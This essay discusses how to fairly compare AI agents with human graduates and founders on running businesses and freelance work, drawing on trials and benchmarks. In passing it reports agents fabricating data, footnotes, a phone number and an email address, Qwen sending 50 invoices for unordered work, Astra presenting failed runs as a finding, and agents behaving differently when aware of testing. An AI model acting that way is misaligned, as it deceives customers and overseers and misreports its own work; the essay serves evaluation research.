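People who consent to a study know they are in one, so it seems fair to tell the agents too. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in their App Store trial that it was being tested, partly because capable models increasingly recognize tests anyway. They argue that this awareness matters little when measuring ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. It matters more when measuring conduct, since an agent that avoids spam when it knows it is being tested might not avoid it later.

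### Money, accounts and contacts

The agents' starting positions have varied a lot. The GutCheck agent began with an app that already had users, while Bottleneck Labs' later agents had only $300. A graduate with $1,000 and no product wouldn't be a fair match for either.

Equal stakes aren't enough if people can quietly add to theirs. A graduate might use her own design software or an advertising account she opened years ago. The stake should pay for everything the business uses, and the testers should check that it does.

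Accounts and legal identity are easy to equalize. A graduate can open a business account but may wait days for approval, and an agent can't open one in its own name. Testers should register all the businesses themselves, open their accounts on the same day and make a small test payment from each. Such a payment would probably have exposed the faulty card in the GutCheck trial.

In a trial about selling to strangers, every business needs a new trading name, and participants shouldn't advertise it to people they know. The checkout page can ask buyers whether they know who runs the business, so testers can count those sales separately. The same rule should apply to people who follow AI experiments, because they gave the AI Village's agents an audience that most newcomers lack. Founders would lose the most from this rule, since contacts are a large part of what experience gives them, and their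 results would understate what they could earn in ordinary life.

### Time

Equal time can mean the same calendar days, the same working hours or the same cost.

An agent can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Equalizing working hours would mean stopping the agent after 40 hours, but strangers would then have less than two days to notice its business, compared with seven days for a person's business.

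Equalizing cost is worse because an agent's cost depends heavily on its harness. Bottleneck Labs spent about $400 per agent on model fees over 72 hours, which would buy 16 hours of a graduate's time at $25 an hour. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues spent $25 on building and submitting the app and about $975 on checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent later cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being prompted. If a person had received the same budget, her working time would have depended mostly on how often the agent checked for Apple's decision.

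For a business goal, it is best to give the person and the agent the same amount of calendar time, because an owner waits a week whichever one does the work, and customers need time to respond. The agent then benefits from working at night, as it would in real use. Testers should still report the hours and costs for both.

Human participants need reasonable hours. *AwarenessBench* limits its human test to about five hours and recommends a break every 60 to 90 minutes. Nobody could work well through the 77 hours of Make Me a Million-Bench, so a trial that required it would mainly measure exhaustion.

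### Practice and memory

An agent can benefit from practice that it doesn't remember. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs before their trial and fixed faults in the harness after each. A graduate who first sees the shop software when the trial starts wouldn't have this advantage. People and agents should both rehearse with the tools, for example by setting up a dummy shop and refunding a dummy order. But the rehearsal shouldn't include choosing a business, since that is a large part of what the trial is supposed to test.

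Each person should take part only once, because a second attempt would benefit from the first. *M3-BENCH* allows one account per person and uses fraud checks to catch duplicates. An agent can make many attempts if each starts with empty notes, though the model may have learned about earlier trials in training. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of their published tests. A simple remedy is to give everyone the same short summary of previous results, so that the human participants also know about earlier trials, including how well the funeral programs sold.

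The human and the agent don't need equal memory during the week. If an agent forgets an order because its notes are poor, a business owner using that agent would suffer the same loss. The tester only has to choose a harness that an owner might reasonably use.

### Interface and harness

Testers should give people and agents the same information and possible actions, but Firestone's work on fair comparisons suggests that their interfaces can differ. If an agent's software reports how many visitors each advertisement brought, a person needs the same figures on a page she can read.

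Testers should also report how much effort they put into preparing each side. An AI company might spend months improving its harness and ten minutes writing instructions for people, or a skeptic might do the reverse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that poor preparation can lower people's scores as well as a model's. Preparing an agent can be fairly quick. Kapoor and colleagues needed about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. But a richer harness raised the agents' final assets in MerchantBench by half, so testers should choose the harness before the trial and keep it fixed.

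### Help from staff

A rule of "no human help" favors people, even though it sounds fair. An agent might lose a day on a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, whereas a graduate would solve it in seconds.

Too much help causes the opposite problem, so Kapoor and colleagues sorted the help their agent received by cause. People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions had causes unrelated to the agent's ability, including Apple's block on automated clicks in its login checks, Apple's requirement that a person approve the release, and a crash of the harness. The fifth was due to the agent's own failure to find login details it already had. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgment call.

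In a business trial, a help desk could solve CAPTCHAs, enter phone codes and complete identity checks for anyone who asks, but its staff shouldn't offer ideas. Advice like a supporter's tip that GPT-5.4 could open a YouTube channel makes a result hard to interpret.

Agents and people should both have to pay for physical work. Anthropic's instructions for Project Vend told the agent that Andon Labs' staff would restock and inspect the machine for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for seven office vending machines. A fee makes the agent consider whether the work is worth paying for and puts the cost in the accounts. Graduates who have to work through a laptop should pay the same fee.

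Requests for help shouldn't lower the score, though. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it partly on avoidable requests, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a phone number for Apple instead of asking for one. A graduate who worried about looking incompetent might do the same.

### What customers know

Some people buy from an AI because it is a novelty, and others avoid it because they don't trust it. Either reaction could affect sales more than a difference in business skill does. Hiding which sellers are AIs would remove the problem but mislead customers, who may reasonably want to know.

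A better solution is to put the same notice on every site, saying that the business is part of a study and that either a person or an AI may be running it. The notice might reduce sales, but it should affect all the businesses about equally. Customers could still guess that an AI is running a business if they get a detailed reply at four in the morning, so testers could ask buyers afterwards whether they had assumed it was a person or an AI. Testers should also wait until the last sale before publicizing the trial.

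### May the people use AI?

*AwarenessBench* bans human participants from using chatbots and search engines. The sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows the internet but not AI assistance. Such bans make sense for measuring what people can do by themselves. But a graduate who starts a business in late 2026 will probably use AI, so an owner choosing between her and an agent would learn more from a trial that allows it.

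The trial in Kenya suggests that allowing AI wouldn't simply raise everyone's results. The researchers gave 322 business owners an assistant based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp for advice, and gave another 318 a standard business guide. The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant. Those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better, though the evidence for this is weaker.

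The final version of the study found that neither the questions nor the advice explained the gap, although an early version had suggested that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. The gap seemed to come from which advice owners chose to follow. For example, an assistant might suggest both cutting prices and renting out new gaming accessories, and the owner has to recognize which will be profitable. The same could happen with graduates, so an average for graduates with AI could hide that it helped some and hurt others.

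The trial doesn't measure how people perform without any AI. Otis and colleagues report that 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and nothing stopped the owners with the guide from continuing. A group of graduates "without AI" must therefore be supervised as well as told not to use it.

GPT-4 is also old, and it only gave advice. A graduate can now hand most of the work to an agent, and if she does, her result will reflect the agent's ability more than her own. Testers should record which decisions she made herself.

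### A one-week trial with $1,000

The following design applies these controls to one instruction: "Make as much profit as you can in seven days." It divides 80 businesses, each with $1,000, into four groups of 20. Each group needs about 20 businesses to detect a difference as large as 50% versus 10% in the share that make a profit.

| | Graduates without AI | Graduates with AI | Founders | Agents |
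|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Degree within the past year, never ran a business | Same | Ran a business that made a profit for at least a year | One model in one harness, with empty notes |
| AI tools | None | Up to $200 of use | Up to $200 of use | Not applicable |
| Working time | Up to 40 hours | Up to 40 hours | Up to 40 hours | Up to 168 hours |
| Pay or fees | $25 an hour | $25 an hour | $100 an hour | Up to $1,500 in model fees |

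The testers recruit 40 graduates and randomly assign them to work with or without AI, balancing the two groups for sales experience and weekly chatbot use. Founders may use AI, so comparing them with the graduates who work with AI shows roughly what experience adds.

All the people work in one supervised room without their own phones, and can choose their hours while the room is open. The graduates without AI can use ordinary web search, but the testers block chatbots and AI summaries. Everybody may use the automatic tools built into advertising platforms, since advertising without them has become difficult.

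The trial runs in four separate weeks, avoiding December, with five businesses from each group in each week. This spreads out the effects of a good or bad week and keeps all 80 businesses from bidding for the same advertising space at once. The testers close the shops after seven days but keep the accounts open for another 30, so that late refunds count. Profit is the final balance minus $1,000. A second figure also subtracts wages or model fees.

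Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for tests in real settings, and each has a counterpart here:

1. **State the ability being tested.** It is the ability to choose something to sell and sell it to strangers at a profit within a week, using a laptop.
2. **Record interventions.** The help desk notes when, why and how it helped anyone, people included.
3. **Analyze and publish the logs.** Participants agree to screen recordings, and the testers remove customers' details before release.
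4. **Monitor in real time.** A program checks outgoing messages and invoices, and a member of staff can stop them. Bottleneck Labs stopped its agents only after strangers had complained.
5. **Do dry runs.** A pilot week with four businesses tests the rules, accounts and harness.
6. **Report the cost.** This includes the cost of unsuccessful attempts.

Most of the prices below are assumptions, chosen to show the likely scale. People's hours include a four-hour practice session.

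| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' pay | 40 × 44 hours × $25 | $44,000 |
| Founders' pay | 20 × 44 hours × $100 | $88,000 |
| People's stakes and bonuses | 60 × $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Agents' stakes | 20 × $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Agents' model fees | 20 × $1,500 | $30,000 |
| AI tools for people | 40 × $200 | $8,000 |
| Setting up accounts and computers | 80 × 8 hours × $40 | $25,600 |
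| Help desk and monitoring, day and night | 672 hours × $40 | $26,880 |
| Judges | 80 × 2 judges × 2 hours × $75 | $24,000 |
| Room, equipment, bookkeeping and ethics review | Estimate | $30,000 |
| Pilot week | Estimate | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$376,480** |

The budget assumes that every business loses its whole stake, so the real cost would probably be lower. With the bonus formula above, a person who loses everything costs the testers $1,000, and one who breaks even costs them $500. The model fees are more uncertain because the estimate of about $930 per agent per week uses the rate Bottleneck Labs paid, and most of its agents slept for much of the time. A busier agent could cost more.

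Founders account for about a third of the total cost. A trial with only agents and graduates working without AI would cost roughly half as much and still test the central claim that a graduate would do no better than an agent.

#### Judging without knowing who did the work

Since a week's profit depends heavily on luck, two outside judges with business experience also rate each participant's decisions. An assistant first turns every log into a standard summary of what the participant knew, did and spent each day. The summaries leave out the final balance, the exact time of each action and the participant's wording, any of which could bias the judges.

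The judges then guess whether a person or an agent ran each business. Because people run 60 of the 80 businesses, a judge who always guesses "person" will be right 75% of the time. If the judges do much better than that, the disguise has failed and their ratings deserve less trust. The testers should also report how closely the two judges agree.

#### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

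Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, testers should state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this before the test. Here, before the pilot, they could register with a third party that the main measure is the share of businesses that make a profit. They could also register predictions from people who expect the agents to match graduates and from people who don't.

| Result | What the testers may claim |
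|---|---|
| Significantly more graduates without AI than agents make a profit | This agent falls short of graduates like these at this goal |
| Significantly more agents than graduates without AI make a profit | This agent does better than graduates like these at this goal |
| The difference isn't significant | The trial hasn't shown that either is better, and it may have missed a moderate difference |
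| No business in either group makes a profit | The goal was too hard to separate the groups by profit |

The testers would also have to define "significantly." With the usual 5% threshold and a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test), if two of the 20 agents made a profit, at least nine of the 20 graduates would have to do so before the testers could claim that the graduates did significantly better.

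The last result in the table is quite possible, given how the agents have done so far. Twenty failures out of twenty would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The testers would then have to rely on sales to strangers, the cost of winning each customer and the judges' ratings, which they should also name in advance.

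## Which comparison answers which question?

The one-week trial would be expensive, and many people deciding about an agent could ignore the result. A client who hires designers wants to know whether an agent's designs are as good as the designers' own. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what an agent can break into, and data on how well graduates sell funeral programs wouldn't help it find out.

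| Question | Who might ask it | What to compare the agent with |
|---|---|---|
| Can it replace paid work? | A client who hires freelancers | Finished work from a professional |
| Is it worth the money? | An owner with a fixed budget | What the same money buys from people |
| Does it make people more effective? | A manager with a team | Similar people without the agent |
| Could it do serious harm by itself? | A government or an AI developer | A fixed threshold |
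| Can it cope with missing instructions? | An employer with a vague job to hand over | A matched graduate |

### Can an agent replace paid work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Professionals had already completed the projects, taking 28.9 hours on average. An agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

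In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. According to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, those projects were worth $1,720. That is 1.2% of the total value of all 240 projects, so Manus mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better harnesses explain some of the rise. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), models had one hour per project in the early tests. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second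 agent to criticize their work. But Anthropic's table gives only 17.9% for the slightly older Fable 5.1, so the model itself probably matters a great deal too.

Human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a 3D model that a judge would have to open to see that it was malformed.

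The index holds agents to a high standard because it contains only work that professionals finished and were willing to share, not jobs that freelancers botched or abandoned. If a client hired a random freelancer for each of the 240 projects, some freelancers would presumably fail, so the human score to compare with 41.3% is probably below 100%.

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025) also uses professionals' work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks of about seven hours each, taken from their own jobs. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

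These percentages don't mean the same thing as an automation rate. In a head-to-head contest with 14% ties, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 57% of the time, so 74% is above parity. On the Remote Labor Index, a professional as good as the original freelancer could score much higher than 57%, because evaluators only judge whether the work is good enough.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that models' results against professionals at GDPval have had muted economic effects because the tasks are too clean and self-contained to represent whole jobs. Slow economic effects alone are weak evidence for this, since electricity and computers also took decades to spread, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho provided more direct evidence by giving agents three tasks from his own work: rebuilding an interactive website, writing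 an article about survey results and copying a finished article onto two websites. They failed at all three. Even in the copying task, which is tedious work that normally takes him about two hours, one agent made up the footnotes.

Those agents are now old, and three tasks is a very small sample. Still, Brand and Burnham reach a similar conclusion about both benchmarks. They expect high scores to mean that workers will spend more time planning, delegating and checking, not that agents can do entire jobs.

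In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents work as well as what they produce. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design, where people mostly worked by eye. The agents were 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to hide what they couldn't do.

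### Is it worth the money?

Cheap work that is sometimes unusable can still be a bargain. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a professional only if the agent fails. Let *p* be the agent's chance of producing acceptable work, *H* the professional's price, *A* the cost of running the agent and *C* the cost of checking its work. Trying the agent saves money on average if:

*p* × *H* > *A* + *C*

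The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633. In the July tests, Claude Fable 5 could use up to $150 in model fees per project. The table assumes an agent that spends the full $150.

| Success rate | Average saving on professionals' fees | Left to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16 | −$134 |
| 15.8% | $100 | −$50 |
| 41.3% | $261 | $111 |

At 41.3%, the client comes out ahead if checking costs less than $111. But the median project cost only $200, and on a project of that size the average saving would be $83, less than the agent's fees. (This assumes that agents succeed equally often at cheap and expensive projects. The Center for AI Safety did find that newer models' success doesn't fall on projects that take people longer.)

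A client choosing between models should also compare them on equal budgets. In the July tests, Fable 5's budget per project was three times that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 because its fees were higher, so the tests don't show which model does the most for $50.

For the many goals with no clear pass or fail, researchers proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than people for the same money, and above it, less.

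The researchers tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. They worked in four steps:

1. **Estimate what people achieve per dollar.** Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that made training 9.8% faster in total. From this and an AI model's estimates for other entries, the researchers settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.
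2. **Measure what agents achieve per dollar.** Six models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and computing.
3. **Rerun the agents' solutions.** Training times vary by chance, so some apparent improvements disappear.
4. **Find where the two curves cross.**

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was $0. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human labor would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

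These figures depend heavily on the first step. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The human estimate also makes people look cheaper than they were because it includes only labor, while computing made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs.

An owner could use the same method to compare an agent's profit with a graduate's. The method works best when progress is steady, but a business may earn nothing for months and then find one large customer. The same budget may also pay for more agents than graduates. If a model costs a tenth of a graduate's wages, the owner should compare the graduate's profit with the combined result of ten agents, including the ones that lose money.

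### Does it make people more effective?

A manager who plans to give her staff an agent should compare people who have it with similar people who don't, ideally by assigning it at random. The trial of AI business advice in Kenya did this and found no clear average effect on revenue and profit.

Whether AI speeds people up seems to depend on how they use it. In the study of 48 freelancers, Wang and colleagues found that using AI to help with parts of a familiar process made people 24.3% more efficient. Handing the work over to AI slowed them by 17.7%, mostly because they had to check and fix the results. But the freelancers chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

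Some researchers argue that AI evaluation in general should shift toward testing teams of people and AI. They reason that developers try to improve whatever benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that set AI against people encourage them to build replacements for people. They add that such benchmarks give an AI no credit for being a good colleague, for example by asking a useful question or making its mistakes easy to spot. As a start, they suggest assigning the same software problems to people alone, an AI alone, people working with an AI in real time, and people who hand work to an AI and come back to it later.

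Testing agents as part of a team could reverse their ranking from solo tests. One agent might complete 40% of jobs alone but hide its failures, while another completes 30% but asks for help whenever it is unsure. The first would score higher on a solo test, but a manager might get more done with the second because she wouldn't have to check all its work for errors.

The main objection is that a team's result doesn't show what the agent can do alone. A capable person can rescue a weak agent, as visitors to the AI Village did when they noticed an email address that Claude had invented. An owner who plans to leave an agent alone with a bank card first needs to see it work unaided. The researchers largely accept this. They would keep solo tests for screening models and agree that driverless cars need them, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. They may well be right that benchmarks influence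 what developers build, but a solo test that influences them badly can still measure solo ability accurately.

### Could it do serious harm by itself?

Comparing agents with graduates is mostly irrelevant to safety. Anthropic limits what Claude Fable 5.2 will do in biology and cybersecurity because people could misuse its abilities to build bioweapons or launch wide-reaching cyberattacks. The strength of that reason doesn't depend on how many graduates could do the same.

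One useful threshold for an agent acting alone is whether it can earn more than it costs to run, because it could then keep going without its owner's money. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had no real customers and fell far short of that threshold, which is clear without a graduate's result for comparison.

But they might have reached the threshold dishonestly. Qwen's 50 invoices for work nobody had ordered averaged $247 each, and running an agent cost about $400, so two payments would have covered its costs. Such income has to count in a test of whether an agent could support itself, since an agent willing to cheat may not need customers, but it should not count in a test of business skill.

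Safety testers should also give more weight to rare successes than most owners would. Even one success in fifty attempts at something dangerous may matter, because someone can run the agent fifty times.

The number of agents matters too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A thousand agents could do far more damage than one graduate, even if each agent were no better than the graduate at writing fraudulent invoices.

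Some safety tests do involve people. To find out whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a weapon, testers can compare amateurs who have the chatbot with amateurs who don't. This is the same comparison the manager makes, but here a large improvement is a reason for concern.

### What can a matched graduate show?

Comparing an agent with a matched graduate shows whether the agent handles missing instructions as well as an inexperienced person would. This matters to an employer deciding whether to give an agent a vague assignment that would normally go to a junior employee.

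Profit is a blunt way to find out, because it also depends on luck, advertising prices and whether a website accepts the agent's login. A more direct test would use one job with two sets of instructions. Some graduates and some copies of the agent would get a full brief, and others only a sentence. Judges would score all the work by the same standard, and testers would calculate for each group:

cost of missing instructions = average score with full brief − average score with short brief

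Suppose the agents average 80 with the full brief and 50 with the short one, while the graduates average 70 and 60. The agents are better at the job when somebody explains it, but they drop 30 points without the explanation, while the graduates drop only 10. If the agents instead averaged 55 and 50, they would still do worse than the graduates on the short brief, but mainly because they were bad at the job. The missing instructions would explain very little of the gap.

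The two briefs must go to different graduates, since anyone who had read the full one would remember it. Testers would also have to choose a job where the short brief leaves several good options open. Otherwise they would be testing whether people and agents can guess what the full brief contained.

Patwardhan and colleagues tried something like the agents' half of this test. When they gave a model less context for GDPval tasks, its performance fell. A person's performance would probably fall too, so this doesn't show that missing context affects models more than people.

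### Do results on specified tasks carry over to open-ended goals?

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that performance on specified tasks predicts only some of the abilities an open-ended goal requires. If it predicted all of them, testers could skip the expensive business trials and look up an agent's score on the Remote Labor Index.

The most direct evidence comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI and graded the work by the standards the organization applies to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

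The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

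Newer models still fall short of employees. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. But Epoch's employees know their organization and its style, and a new graduate might not have met that standard either.

Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects but lost money in all five of the real businesses it ran in Make Me a Million-Bench. If each business had also had a 41.3% chance of making a profit, there would have been only about a 7% chance of all five failing to do so. This suggests that its chance of making a profit was lower than 41.3%, though five businesses are too few to be sure.

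Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. Finding customers usually involves both, so a high automation rate is good evidence that an agent can make something worth selling but weak evidence that it can find buyers. Similarly, the GutCheck agent improved the app's code but attracted only five new users.

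Models' scores on the Remote Labor Index only sometimes match their performance in simulated businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are almost level on the index, at 21.3% and 20.8%, but Astra's average balance on Vending-Bench 2 is 68% higher. Claude Fable 5, however, beats Claude Opus 4.8 on both the index and CEO-Bench. Two pairs of models are far too few to measure a correlation, and the agent doesn't choose the type of business in either simulation.

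A better test would put a dozen or more models through both the freelance projects and a real-money trial, then check whether the same models do well at each. Make Me a Million-Bench included only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three models will match exactly one time in six by chance.
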